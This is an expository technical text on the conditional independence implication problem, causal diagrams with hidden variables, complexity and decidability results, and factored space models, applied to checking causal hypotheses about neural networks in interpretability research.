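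A diagram with hidden variables can produce a distribution over its visible variables if some distribution satisfies the whole diagram and gives the visible distribution when we sum over the hidden variables. The hidden variables may have any number of values. Diagram G observationally dominates diagram G′ if G can produce every visible distribution that G′ can, however many values the visible variables have. In that case, G′ entails G. Two diagrams that dominate each other are observationally equivalent. When there are no hidden variables, deciding dominance is the inclusion problem.

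With two visible variables, the diagrams X → Y and X ← U → Y, where U is hidden, are equivalent because each can produce every distribution of X and Y. With three or more, two diagrams can imply the same independences among the visible variables but differ in which distributions they can produce. D-separation identifies all of those independences, but a diagram with hidden variables can also limit how strongly the visible ones depend on each other. Ansanelli and colleagues call these limits inequality constraints.

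For example, let X, Y and Z have no arrows between them, and let each pair share one hidden cause. A influences X and Y, B influences X and Z, and C influences Y and Z. The diagram, known as the triangle, implies no independences among X, Y and Z. But it can't produce three copies of a fair coin flip, because X has to divide its dependence between two unrelated sources:

- Y gives information about X only through A, so I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; A).
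- Z gives information about X only through B, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; B).
- A and B are independent, so what they reveal about X separately adds up to at most what they reveal together: I(X; A) + I(X; B) ≤ I(X; A, B) ≤ H(X).

Combining these gives an inequality that mentions only visible variables:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z) ≤ H(X).

Three copies of a fair coin flip violate the inequality, since 1 + 1 is more than 1. If each copy is independently wrong 1% of the time, each pair shares about 0.86 bits, so the left side is about 1.72 and the inequality still fails. These noisy copies have no independences, conditional or unconditional. A method that looked only for independences would therefore not rule out the triangle, but the inequality does.

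Inequality constraints also have a practical advantage when data are limited. In a finite sample, an independence almost never holds exactly, even if it holds in the underlying distribution. Ansanelli and colleagues expect most distributions to be far enough from the boundary of an inequality constraint that sampling error won't change whether the constraint appears to hold.

### How much observation leaves open

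Ansanelli and colleagues classify all diagrams with a given number of visible variables in a fixed order to find out how common inequality constraints are. They first remove differences between diagrams that no experiment on the visible variables could detect, such as an extra hidden cause whose effects all already share another hidden cause. They then merge diagrams they can prove equivalent using known rules, and separate those they can prove different using other rules. One way to prove two diagrams different is to find a set of outcomes that can be exactly the ones with nonzero probability under one diagram but not under the other.

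| Visible variables | Diagrams | Classes of equivalent diagrams | Classes that independences alone identify | Classes with inequality constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 15 | 10 as reported, but 9 by the paper's own list | 5 |
| 4 | 7,296 | 1,253 to 1,444 | 114 | At least 85.2% |

The paper's text gives ten identifiable classes for three variables, but the count should be nine, because its derivation lists six classes that imply no independences, and independences can't tell these six apart. Ten is the number of different independence patterns, including the empty pattern that the six classes share. The six include the triangle and the class of diagrams that can produce every distribution.

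The exact number of classes for four variables is still unknown because some pairs of diagrams remain unresolved. The total is at least 1,253, so the 114 classes that independences identify are less than 10% of it. The finding that at least 85.2% of classes have inequality constraints depends on an earlier theorem that a diagram has no such constraints exactly when it is equivalent to some diagram without hidden variables. Diagrams with four variables and no hidden ones form 185 Markov equivalence classes, so at most 185 classes, or 14.8% of the total, have no inequality constraints.

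These percentages count classes of diagrams, so they don't measure how often a real system violates an inequality. But they imply that when a hypothesis omits variables, independences usually aren't enough to identify even its class. Hidden variables also make entailment harder to decide. With one premise and no hidden variables, d-separation decides every case, but Ansanelli and colleagues report that no known set of rules decides dominance for every pair of diagrams with hidden variables.

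### When a hypothesis omits most of the units

The direct adding network described earlier has hidden units u = a + b, v = a + b + c and w = c, and its output O is v. The hypothesis that it adds in two steps uses the variables a, b, c, O and a partial sum S, which we can read from u. It omits v and w. To draw the network's diagram without v, we replace v with arrows from its parents a, b and c directly to its child O. This is one of the simplifications that Ansanelli and colleagues use. We can also drop w because it has no effect on the output.

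| | Arrows into S | Arrows into O |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | From a and b | From S and c |
| Network with v and w omitted | From a and b | From a, b and c |

The hypothesis implies O ⟂ (a, b) | S, c, but the network's own diagram doesn't. The independence holds in this network only because of what v computes. If v were a + 2b + c, the arrows would be the same but the independence would fail. A missing arrow in a hypothesis is therefore a claim about all the omitted units, because it excludes every route through them.

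If the hypothesis also omits the input, its diagram may have no observable consequences. The input can influence every unit in a typical network, so it acts as a hidden common cause of all the named groups. Such a cause can produce any distribution over the groups, since it could contain a list of their values. Observations of the groups therefore cannot contradict the diagram unless the researcher also makes assumptions about the input or what the units compute.

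Intervening on the visible variables reveals much more than observing them. Setting X can change the distribution of Y if X → Y, but not if X and Y only share a hidden cause. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that, once we remove the undetectable differences, no two diagrams allow the same range of results under interventions. So interventions can in principle distinguish all 72 diagrams with three visible variables in a fixed order, while observation can separate them into only 15 classes.

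It is enough for the experimenter to be able to set any combination of the visible variables, each to one fixed value, while observing the others. Ansanelli and colleagues give the example of a researcher who can ask people to stop smoking but can't ethically ask them to start. Switching off a group of units in a neural network is an intervention of this kind. Even unlimited interventions on the named groups can't show whether one influences another directly or through omitted units, but in a neural network a researcher can measure and change those units too.

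## Cases that can be decided, and what they cost

The implication problem becomes decidable if we limit the number of values each variable can take. We then have only finitely many sizes to search for counterexamples, so if we find none, the entailment holds. The limit is realistic for neural networks because computers store each activation with a fixed number of bits.

### Limiting the number of values

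Limiting the number of values a variable can take can change whether an entailment holds. Suppose that any two of X, Y and Z are independent and together determine the third, as in the gadget from Li's proof, and that a fourth variable W determines both X and Y. X and Y are then uniform with the same number of values, k, so together they have k² equally likely combinations, and W must have at least k² values to determine both. If W can have at most three values, k must be 1, so X is constant. If W can have four, the entailment fails, because X and Y can be fair bits and W can be the pair of them.

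As in the search for counterexamples described earlier, we treat the probability of each combination of values as an unknown. Three bits X, Y and Z have eight unknowns, from p₀₀₀ to p₁₁₁. The statement X ⟂ Y | Z then becomes two equations, one for each value of Z:

p₀₀₀ · p₁₁₀ = p₀₁₀ · p₁₀₀ and p₀₀₁ · p₁₁₁ = p₀₁₁ · p₁₀₁.

For binary X, Y and Z, a counterexample to the claim that X ⟂ Y | Z entails X ⟂ Y consists of eight non-negative probabilities that add up to 1, satisfy the two equations for X ⟂ Y | Z (one for each value of Z), and violate the equation for X ⟂ Y. Setting p₀₀₀ and p₁₁₁ to 1/2 and the rest to 0 gives a counterexample, so the entailment fails. Tarski's algorithm can determine whether such numbers exist for any question of this kind.

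The difficulty is the number of unknowns. Ten binary variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values. An activation stored with 16 bits has up to 65,536 values, so ten of them have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 · 10⁴⁸, which is too many unknowns for any computer to list.

Rounding each activation to one bit would bring the number back to 1,024, but it can destroy a conditional independence. Let Z be a random whole number from 0 to 3, and let X and Y both be 1 when Z is odd and 0 when it is even. X and Y are constants given Z, so X ⟂ Y | Z. If we round Z to one bit by recording only whether it is at least 2, X and Y are still identical coin flips given that bit, so they are dependent.

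The limits must also apply to every variable. Li showed in 2021, with a proof involving tilings, that the problem is undecidable if only one variable is limited. This was apparently the first proof of undecidability for conditional independence in probability theory. The result also follows from his 2022 theorem, because adding an irrelevant bit to any question without limits turns it into a question with one limited variable.

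### The cost of deciding bounded questions

Makowski also proved that the version of the problem with limits remains co-NEXPTIME-hard even if all variables are binary. Miika Hannula and colleagues had conjectured that this version might be easier than the general method suggests, especially for binary variables, because the equations have a special form.

Co-NEXPTIME contains every problem solvable in exponential time, some of which provably can't be solved in polynomial time. So no polynomial-time algorithm decides every entailment between binary variables, whether or not P equals NP. There is also no general way to refute false entailments with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.

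The best known upper bound is EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory exponential in the length of the input. Algorithms for the relevant part of real arithmetic need memory polynomial in the length of the formula, but the formula here is exponentially long. EXPSPACE contains co-NEXPTIME, since a program with that much memory can try every possible piece of evidence in turn. Nobody knows whether EXPSPACE is strictly larger, and the exact complexity of the implication problem with limits appears to be open.

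Makowski's proof translates the first section's puzzle of tiling a k-by-k grid into an entailment question. He first changes the puzzle so that the grid wraps around at its edges. Extra symbols on the tiles act as a binary counter that fits only a grid of the right size, and special border tiles mark where the original grid begins and ends. The new puzzle is to decide whether a wrapped grid of limited size has a valid tiling that uses a particular border tile.

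The next step is to build the grid out of independence statements. Let X₁ and X₂ be uniform, and let U be a fair bit that is independent of each of them. If any two of the three determine the third, each value of X₁ occurs with exactly two values of X₂, and vice versa. For example, X₁ could be a random hour on a clock, and X₂ either the same hour or the next one, depending on U. If we draw a line between each value of X₁ and the two values of X₂ it occurs with, the lines form closed loops. A second pair, Y₁ and Y₂, with the same properties and independent of the first, gives the grid its other direction. The combinations of all four variables then form a grid that wraps around both ways, and the limits on how many values the variables can take also limit the grid's size.

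Each grid position also determines a string of bits, W, which serves as its label. The premises have to exclude some labels, although independence statements can't mention particular values. The proof does this with switches. Let F be a fair bit that is independent of W. For each bit Wᵢ, the variable Vᵢ copies F if Wᵢ is 0, and the variable Vᵢ′ copies F if Wᵢ is 1. Otherwise, they are 0. To exclude the label 10 in a two-bit example, we require that W, V₁ and V₂′ together determine F:

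| W | V₁ | V₂′ | Do these three determine F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | F | 0 | Yes |
| 01 | F | F | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 0 | F | Yes |

The requirement holds exactly when the label 10 never occurs.

The rules about neighbouring tiles need a further trick. Each tile occupies a square of four grid positions, and the premises must exclude certain combinations of four labels. Suppose *a* of the four positions in a square have labels from an excluded combination. We choose switches that are all 0 whenever F is 0. When F is 1, they are all 0 only at those *a* positions. Given the square and that these switches are all 0, the probability that F is 1 is *a*/(4 + *a*), which is 0, 1/5, 1/3, 3/7 and 1/2 for *a* from 0 to 4.

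The next premise is that F is determined once we also know the value of an independent variable with 105 equally likely values. Because 105 = 3 · 5 · 7, these values can be divided into thirds, fifths or sevenths, but not halves. So the premise allows up to three labels from the excluded combination, but not all four.

The conclusion of the entailment is that the particular border tile never appears, so a counterexample is a valid tiling that uses this tile. Such a tiling exists exactly when the original puzzle has a solution. Makowski makes all variables binary by using j bits to encode each variable that has up to 2ʲ values, which keeps the question short even when the grid is huge.

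### Restrictions that make entailment easier

Entailment is much easier to decide when no statement has a conditioning set. *Independence Under Incomplete Information* (2025) uses a 1991 algorithm by Geiger, Paz and Pearl that decides these cases in cubic time. To check whether X ⟂ Y follows from a list of premises, where X and Y are non-overlapping groups of variables, we first delete from each premise every variable that isn't in X or Y.

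- If one of the shortened premises is A ⟂ B, where A and B are non-empty and together contain all the variables in X and Y, we can split the question in two. X ⟂ Y holds exactly when the members of X and Y that are in A are independent of each other, and likewise for those in B. We then repeat the procedure for these two smaller questions.
- If there is no such premise, the entailment fails. Let the variables in X and Y be random bits whose sum is always even, and let all others be constant. Any smaller selection of these bits is independent, so the premises hold, but X and Y are dependent.

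An independence question is trivial once one of its sides is empty. The premises (P, Q) ⟂ (R, S), P ⟂ Q and R ⟂ S entail (P, R) ⟂ (Q, S), because the first premise splits that conclusion into P ⟂ Q and R ⟂ S, which are the other two premises.

The counterexample in this procedure uses only bits and constants, so capping the number of values each variable can take never changes the answer, provided the cap is at least two. Li points out that the same is true of saturated statements, which mention every variable under consideration.

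*On the Conditional Independence Implication Problem* (Niepert, Van Gucht and Gyssens, 2008) gives a test for saturated statements that uses only sets. For each statement X ⟂ Y | Z, we list the sets of variables that include all of Z, but not all of X and not all of Y. The entailment holds exactly when every set on the conclusion's list is also on some premise's list. With three single variables, X ⟂ Y | Z has the list {Z}, and X ⟂ Z | Y has the list {Y}. The list for X ⟂ (Y, Z) contains {Y}, {Z} and the empty set. The empty set is on neither premise's list, so the first two statements don't entail the third. For example, if all three variables are copies of one coin flip, the first two statements are true and the third is false.

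If the statements don't mention every variable, the test can refute an entailment but can't prove one. Consider the question of whether

A ⟂ B, C ⟂ D | A and C ⟂ D | B

together entail C ⟂ D. No set is missing, but the entailment is false. Let A and B be fair coin flips, let C be 1 if both are 1, and let D be 1 if at least one of them is. If A is 0, C must be 0, and if A is 1, D must be 1. So one of C and D is always constant given A, which makes them independent, and the same holds given B. But C and D are dependent, because D must be 1 whenever C is.

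Another easy case has only one premise, which may be a mutual independence between several groups of variables. For example, the mutual independence of X₁, X₂ and X₃ given Y is equivalent to two ordinary statements, X₁ ⟂ (X₂, X₃) | Y and X₂ ⟂ X₃ | Y. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* gives an exact condition for one such statement to imply another. Comparing the groups directly isn't enough, because they may overlap. If Z₁ is in both groups, (Z₁, Z₂) ⟂ (Z₁, Z₃) | Y means that Y determines Z₁ and that Z₂ ⟂ Z₃ | (Y, Z₁). The paper therefore converts each statement to a standard form, starting by removing any variable that also appears in the conditioning set.

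| Restriction on the question | What is known |
|---|---|
| The premises are one causal diagram | D-separation answers it in time proportional to the number of arrows |
| No statement has a conditioning set | Cubic-time algorithm |
| Every statement mentions every variable | Finite complete list of rules, and an exact test with sets |
| At most two premises, with no variable repeated within a statement | The semi-graphoid rules are complete |
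| One mutual independence as premise and one as conclusion | Exact condition using a standard form |
| At most four variables | Complete classification |
| Every variable has a limited number of values | Decidable, but co-NEXPTIME-hard |

### Four variables

The coin-flip example with C and D also violates an inequality that is important in the classification of four variables. The Ingleton inequality is

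I(C; D) ≤ I(C; D | A) + I(C; D | B) + I(A; B).

It holds for variables built from independent bits by exclusive-or, but not for all variables. In the example, the right side is zero and the left side is about 0.12 bits.

The inequality holds if we also assume C ⟂ D | B and B ⟂ C | D, which we can show by letting n grow in Matúš's family of inequalities. If we add C ⟂ D | A and A ⟂ B, the right side is zero, so C ⟂ D. This is the entailment from the section on undecidability that Shannon's inequalities aren't enough to prove.

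*No eleventh conditional Ingleton inequality* (2022) completes the list of minimal sets of assumptions that make the Ingleton inequality valid. There are ten, up to symmetry. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) uses such conditional inequalities to derive entailments among four variables, building on Studený's work connecting these inequalities to entailments.

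Four variables have six pairs, and each pair has four possible conditioning sets, which gives 24 basic independence statements. Statements about larger groups are combinations of these. Each basic statement can hold or fail, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, conceivable patterns of independence. František Matúš determined which of them occur in some distribution of discrete variables, which Studený says took an enormous effort. We can use the list of those patterns to decide whether some premises entail a conclusion, by checking whether every pattern that includes the premises also includes the conclusion. Five variables have 80 basic statements and about 1.2 · 10²⁴ conceivable patterns.

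### Adding interventions

A hypothesis about a neural network also predicts the results of interventions, which independence statements can't express. Pearl's causal hierarchy distinguishes statements about observed probabilities, probabilities after an intervention, and counterfactuals, such as whether a hospitalized patient would have stayed healthy with medication. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any causal model satisfies a given list of such statements. It is closely related to entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when no model satisfies the premises and violates the conclusion.

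Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability*, study how the difficulty changes when we restrict the models. Linear constraints can add probabilities, while polynomial constraints can also multiply them, which independence requires. Their constraints may use the summation sign Σ, so a short formula can stand for a sum with exponentially many terms. One formula can then express an independence for all values at once:

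Σ (p(x, y, z) · p(z) − p(x, z) · p(y, z))² = 0.

The table gives the complexity with Σ allowed. "Small" models have only polynomially many random outcomes with nonzero probability.

| Constraints and models | Probabilities | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, any model | NPᴾᴾ | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Linear, diagram given | Hard for NPᴾᴾ and ∃R | NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME |
| Linear, small models | NPᴾᴾ | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
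| Polynomial, any model | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |
| Polynomial, diagram given | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |
| Polynomial, small models | ∃R^Σ | NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME |

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. ∃R is the class of problems that can be translated in polynomial time into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃R^Σ also allows summations in the system, and succ-∃R allows systems that are exponentially large but have a short description. NPᴾᴾ is NP with access to a subroutine that tells whether most of an exponentially large set of cases meet a condition. These classes satisfy NPᴾᴾ ⊆ ∃R^Σ ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXPTIME ⊆ succ-∃R.

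For polynomial constraints on probabilities, allowing only small models reduces the complexity from succ-∃R to a class within PSPACE. With interventions, the complexity falls only to NEXPTIME, because limiting the random outcomes doesn't limit the mechanisms. If a variable has n binary parents, its mechanism must specify what happens for all 2ⁿ combinations of their values, and interventions can produce combinations that would never occur otherwise.

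Supplying the diagram doesn't make any of these problems easier, and it makes linear constraints on interventions harder. Although d-separation is fast, it finds only what the diagram itself implies, and these problems include further constraints.

Checking constraints against a known model is considerably easier than finding out whether any suitable model exists, which is succ-∃R-complete. If we have a causal diagram and all its conditional probabilities, we can check even polynomial constraints on probabilities in polynomial time with the subroutine for majority questions. This is still slow in general, but it is within PSPACE.

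### Few connections or few variables

Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, look for easier cases by restricting which variables appear together. They build a graph that connects two variables if some probability in the constraints involves both. If the graph has low treewidth, meaning it is close to a tree, and the variables have few values, linear constraints on probabilities are tractable.

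For example, the full distribution over a row of 100 binary variables has 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities. If each constraint involves only two neighbours, we can instead work with 99 tables of four probabilities, one for each pair of neighbours. Tables that share a variable must give it the same probabilities. If they do, we can combine them into a full distribution by generating the variables in order, each depending only on the one before it. A linear program with 396 unknowns can therefore decide whether the constraints are satisfiable.

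This method doesn't extend to independence, because the equation p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y) contains a product of unknowns. Ganian and colleagues prove that deciding whether polynomial constraints are satisfiable remains ∃R-complete even if all variables are binary and each probability involves at most one of them.

Interventions make even linear constraints hard. Ganian and colleagues show this with binary variables that appear together only in separate pairs, V and V′. They require that setting either variable in a pair to 1 always makes the other 0. Causal diagrams have no cycles, so at least one of the two has no effect on the other. If V has no effect on V′, then V′ must be 0 even without an intervention. So each pair contains a variable that is always 0, and we can choose which one by choosing the direction of influence.

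These choices can represent truth values in a logical formula, with V standing for a proposition and V′ for its negation. If the formula requires at least one of three propositions or negations to be true, the corresponding constraint is that the probabilities of the three variables being 1 add up to at least 1. Deciding whether all such requirements can hold together is NP-complete, so the causal problem is too.

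This proof depends on not knowing the causal order, which we do know in a feedforward network. But knowing the order isn't enough to make interventions easy in general. Bläser and colleagues show that with Σ, linear constraints on interventions remain PSPACE-complete when the order is given.

Limiting both the number of variables and the number of values each can take helps, even with counterfactuals, as long as the constraints are linear. Ganian and colleagues try every causal order and, for each one, introduce an unknown for every possible combination of mechanisms. Three binary variables have 6 orders with 2⁷ = 128 unknowns each, four have 24 orders with 32,768 each, and five have 120 orders with about two billion each.

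### Worst cases and typical cases

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Makowski's theorem implies that every algorithm is slow on some questions, but those questions could be rare. The known hard ones encode tilings of enormous grids, and a list of findings about a neural network may not resemble them. Similarly, programs that check whether a logical formula can be satisfied routinely handle formulas with many thousands of variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

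For independence, the closest thing to a measurement comes from experiments by Niepert and colleagues, published before anyone had proved the implication problem undecidable. They developed polynomial-time approximations of their set-based test. They found tests of this kind very effective at refuting false entailments, and compared the results with those of an earlier algorithm by Bouckaert and Studený. But such a test may leave valid entailments unresolved, and its success on one collection of questions doesn't show how difficult another is.

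No study seems to have measured how hard implication questions typically are in practice, in interpretability or elsewhere. To measure this for interpretability, someone would first have to collect questions that researchers need to answer.

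## Independence in networks that compute deterministically

A language model may sample its next word at random, but apart from small rounding effects, it computes the same activations every time it processes the same prompt. All other randomness in the activations comes from the choice of input. Many independences in such a network hold automatically and are not evidence of how the network is wired.

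### Fixing the input

Let X be the complete input and H₁, …, Hₙ the activations of the units. Each Hᵢ is a function of X, so P(hᵢ | x) is 1 for one value of Hᵢ and 0 for all others. A full list of activations has probability 1 given x if every entry is correct and 0 otherwise, which is also the product of the separate probabilities. Therefore

P(x, h₁, …, hₙ) = P(x) · P(h₁ | x) · … · P(hₙ | x).

This is the factorization of a diagram with one arrow from the input to each unit and no other arrows. Every deterministic network satisfies this diagram, whatever its weights, number of layers or input distribution.

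We can also derive this independence from the graph. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes deterministic propagation, an operation that replaces the arrows leaving a deterministic node with arrows from that node's parents. If the graph is X → H₁ → H₂ → H₃, applying the operation to H₁ replaces H₁ → H₂ with X → H₂. Applying it to H₂ then replaces H₂ → H₃ with X → H₃, so every arrow starts at the input.

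The adding network has hidden units u = a + b, v = a + b + c and w = c. A network could compute all three units directly from the digits, compute u first and then v as u + w, or compute v first and then u as v − w. As with the two-step and direct networks, no statistic of the activations can distinguish these three methods.

Whole layers of a language model are even less informative. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position, so the activations of any complete layer, taken over all positions, determine the prompt. The proof relies on the activations being very smooth functions of the weights. Because of this smoothness, the weights that give two different prompts the same activations are either all possible weights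 or a set of zero volume. Some weights do separate the prompts, so the set has zero volume. Random initialization almost surely avoids it, and so does any finite number of training steps.

The theorem doesn't cover rounded activations or activation functions with sharp corners. Real computers round activations, but Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same ones. GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026).

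If three layers L₁, L₂ and L₃ each determine the prompt, they also determine one another. Any layer is then constant given any other, so L₁ ⟂ L₃ | L₂ holds, but so do L₁ ⟂ L₂ | L₃ and L₂ ⟂ L₃ | L₁. The forum post *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* gives the example of one temperature in Fahrenheit, Celsius and kelvin, which satisfies all three of the corresponding chains.

Layers like these satisfy a diagram exactly when only one of its nodes has no parents. Every other node is constant given its parents, which the factorization allows. Two nodes without parents would have to be independent, which they can't be unless the prompt never varies. The chain from the last layer back to the first therefore fits as well as the true order, so independences between whole layers don't determine the order of computation. Smaller groups of units may have less trivial independences because they lose information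 about the input.

### Why faithfulness fails

Faithfulness requires a diagram that implies every independence in the distribution. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, give a simple example where no such diagram exists. Let X be a list of numbers, let Y be their average, and let Z be Y plus independent noise. If X is (2, 4), then Y is 3 and Z is 3 plus noise. Two independences hold:

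- X ⟂ Z | Y, because Z depends on the list only through its average.
- Y ⟂ Z | X, because the list already determines the average.

Suppose some diagram on X, Y and Z implied both independences. Two nodes joined by an arrow are never d-separated, so the diagram would have no arrow between X and Z or between Y and Z. Z would then have no arrows, and the diagram would falsely imply that Z is independent of X and Y. The natural diagram, X → Y → Z, implies the first independence by d-separation but not the second.

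The exclusive-or example from the first section violates faithfulness only because its bits are exactly fair. In this example, faithfulness fails for any distribution of the list under which Z still depends on the average. Neural networks contain such violations throughout, because each unit is a function of earlier units. Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues report that when some variables determine others, standard algorithms for learning diagrams from data miss many dependences and so produce incorrect diagrams.

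Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to diagrams in which some nodes are marked as functions of their parents. Their test, D-separation with a capital D, also closes a path if the conditioning set determines any node on it. *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the difference with a node w that influences both x and y. If w is a function of z, fixing z fixes w, so z D-separates x and y, whereas ordinary d-separation leaves the path through w open.

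In *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, Mooij (2026) shows that we can get the same answers by enlarging the conditioning set and then using ordinary d-separation. We add every deterministic node whose parents are all in the set, and repeat until no more can be added. If the set contains a neural network's complete input, this adds every unit, so the test finds all the automatic independences described above.

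D-separation covers the example of the average under the definition that Pearl and colleagues give, although Garrabrant and colleagues state that it doesn't. Under that definition, a path is closed if the conditioning set determines any node on it, including its end nodes. In the example, X determines Y, so conditioning on X closes every path that includes Y.

D-separation does miss other independences. In the two-step adding network, whose output O is u + w with w = c, we can recover u as O − c. So u is constant given O and c, and

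u ⟂ (a, b) | O, c.

The enlargement only goes from parents to children, so O and c never lead it to add u, and the path a → u stays open. Both u ⟂ (a, b) | O, c and O ⟂ (a, b) | u, c hold. Swapping u and O turns one into the other, so this pair of independences doesn't show which of the two the network computes first.

According to Pearl and colleagues, D-separation finds every independence that follows from a diagram and a list of its deterministic nodes. The independence it misses here depends on which function the output computes. If O were the larger of u and c, we couldn't always recover u. A test has to use the functions to find such independences.

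### Factored spaces and histories

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the diagram with a list of independent sources of randomness, which they call background variables. Each outcome ω specifies a value for every source, and the set of all combinations is a factored space, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ. The sets Ω₁, …, Ωₙ are its factors. The probabilities can be anything that makes the sources independent:

P(ω) = P(ω₁) · … · P(ωₙ).

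Every function on Ω counts as a variable. In the adding network with independent digits, the factors are a, b and c, and Ω has 1,000 elements. The units u, v and w, the output O and the hypothesised partial sum S are all functions on Ω. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction needs two separate models because no single causal diagram can represent variables that determine one another. They mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them, but don't develop it.

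We find independences in a factored space by computing each variable's history. When nothing is known, a variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of u is {a, b}, and the history of O is {a, b, c}. The history of v − u is {c}, because a and b cancel.

Conditioning can make the factors depend on each other, so the general definition has an extra requirement. Let C be the event that we condition on. The history of X given C is the smallest set J of factors such that

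- within C, the factors in J determine X, and
- within C, every combination of values that the factors in J can take occurs with every combination that the other factors can take.

There is always a unique smallest set, because if two sets meet these requirements, their intersection does too. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z of Z, their histories given Z = z have no factor in common.

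For example, let A and B be the results of coins 1 and 2, which may be biased, and let V be their exclusive-or.

| Variable | History with nothing known | History given A = 0 | History given V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1} | Empty | {1, 2} |
| B | {2} | {2} | {1, 2} |
| V | {1, 2} | {2} | Empty |

Given V = 0, the possible outcomes are 00 and 11. Coin 1 determines A, but {1} fails the second requirement because a 0 on coin 1 can't occur with a 1 on coin 2. The history of A therefore includes both coins. V is constant, so its history is empty. Given A = 0, the possible outcomes are 00 and 01, and V equals B, so both depend only on coin 2. The histories given V = 1 are the same as those given V = 0, and the histories given A = 1 are the same as those given A = 0.

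A and B are structurally independent, but not given V. A and V aren't structurally independent because both depend on coin 1, although A ⟂ V does hold when the coins are fair. A slight bias in coin 2 breaks this independence. If coin 2 shows 0 with probability 0.51, V is 0 with probability 0.51 when A is 0 and 0.49 when A is 1. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias coin 1 in their version, but that leaves A ⟂ V intact and breaks B ⟂ V.)

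### What the theorem settles

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when X ⟂ Y | Z holds for every choice of probabilities for the factors.

One direction follows from the definitions. If the histories are disjoint given Z = z, then X and Y depend on separate groups of factors, and the second requirement ensures that conditioning on Z = z doesn't make these groups dependent. The converse uses the fact that every factor in a variable's history affects that variable's probabilities for some choice of the factors' probabilities. If X ⟂ Y | Z holds for every choice of these probabilities, no factor can affect both X and Y in this way, so their histories are disjoint.

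An independence is structural if it survives every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities. This is because an independence is a polynomial equation in these probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

The theorem for d-separation is a special case of this one. To convert a diagram into a factored space, we use one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values. If X → Y and both are bits, we need three coins: one for X, one that sets Y when X is 0, and one that sets Y when X is 1. In a space built this way, nodes are structurally independent exactly when they are d-separated. In the adding network, structural independence also covers the independence that d-separation does not imply, because u is constant given O and c and therefore has an empty history.

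Unlike digits, which can be independent, the words of a prompt depend on each other, and nobody has a list of independent factors that generate ordinary text. We can still treat the whole prompt as a single factor, so that each variable's history either contains the prompt or is empty. The theorem then implies, though Garrabrant and colleagues don't mention it, that an independence X ⟂ Y | Z between parts of a neural network holds for every distribution of prompts exactly when, for each value of Z, at least one of X and Y is constant. One example is O ⟂ (a, b) | S, c. Whether any other independence holds depends on which prompts the researcher uses and how often.

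Histories also give an ordering of the variables. Garrabrant and colleagues define X as structurally before Y if Y's history contains all of X's. In the adding network, u is before O because {a, b} is part of {a, b, c}. But u is also before O in the direct network, which never uses u to compute O. The ordering reflects which inputs a quantity depends on, not when the network computes it. Layers that determine the whole prompt all have the same history, so the ordering doesn't distinguish between them.

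### Inferring the factors

In practice a researcher may have a list of which independences hold and which fail, and want to find the factors. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the same theory, studies this problem. A model of the list is any factored space, possibly with unobserved details, in which every independence listed as holding is structural and every independence listed as failing is not.

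Suppose we observe two bits A and B and don't know where they come from. As before, V is their exclusive-or. The list says only that A ⟂ V and that V isn't constant. Garrabrant proves that A is strictly before B in every model:

1. B and V determine A, so every factor in A's history is in the history of B or V. A shares no factors with V, so B's history contains all of A's.
2. A and B determine V, so by the same argument B's history contains all of V's.
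3. V isn't constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor belongs to B's history but not to A's.

For instance, A might be 0 with probability 0.7, and V might independently be 0 with probability 0.8. B then depends on both A and V, and the simplest explanation is that some process computes B from them.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that the observed independences are structural, which is again a form of faithfulness. It fails when A and B are independent fair bits, because then any two of A, B and V are independent. If all three independences were structural, A would share no factors with B or V. But B and V together determine A, so A's history would be empty and A would be constant, which contradicts its being a fair bit.

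It was unclear in 2021 whether any algorithm could always decide if a given ordering follows from a given list. Garrabrant points out that if there were a known limit on the size of the models one has to consider, one could check them all. The implication problem has no computable limit of this kind, but that doesn't settle the question here, because the list concerns a fixed set of observable outcomes and the independences must be structural.

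The theorem also covers only one factored space at a time. Suppose two researchers propose different spaces for the same observations, and both are correct. If each factor has a fixed number of values, Tarski's algorithm can decide what follows from the two spaces together, because the question is about polynomial equations. If factors can have arbitrarily many values, the question includes Li's problem about pairs of diagrams, since we can convert each diagram into factored spaces. No algorithm can then answer it in every case.

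### Undecidability without noise

The implication problem is unchanged, and so remains undecidable, when the units H₁, …, Hₙ must be deterministic functions of a common input. This requirement rules out noise inside the network, but it doesn't rule out any joint distribution of the units. Given any table of probabilities for H₁, …, Hₙ, we can let the input be a list of n values drawn from that table and let each Hᵢ copy the ith entry.

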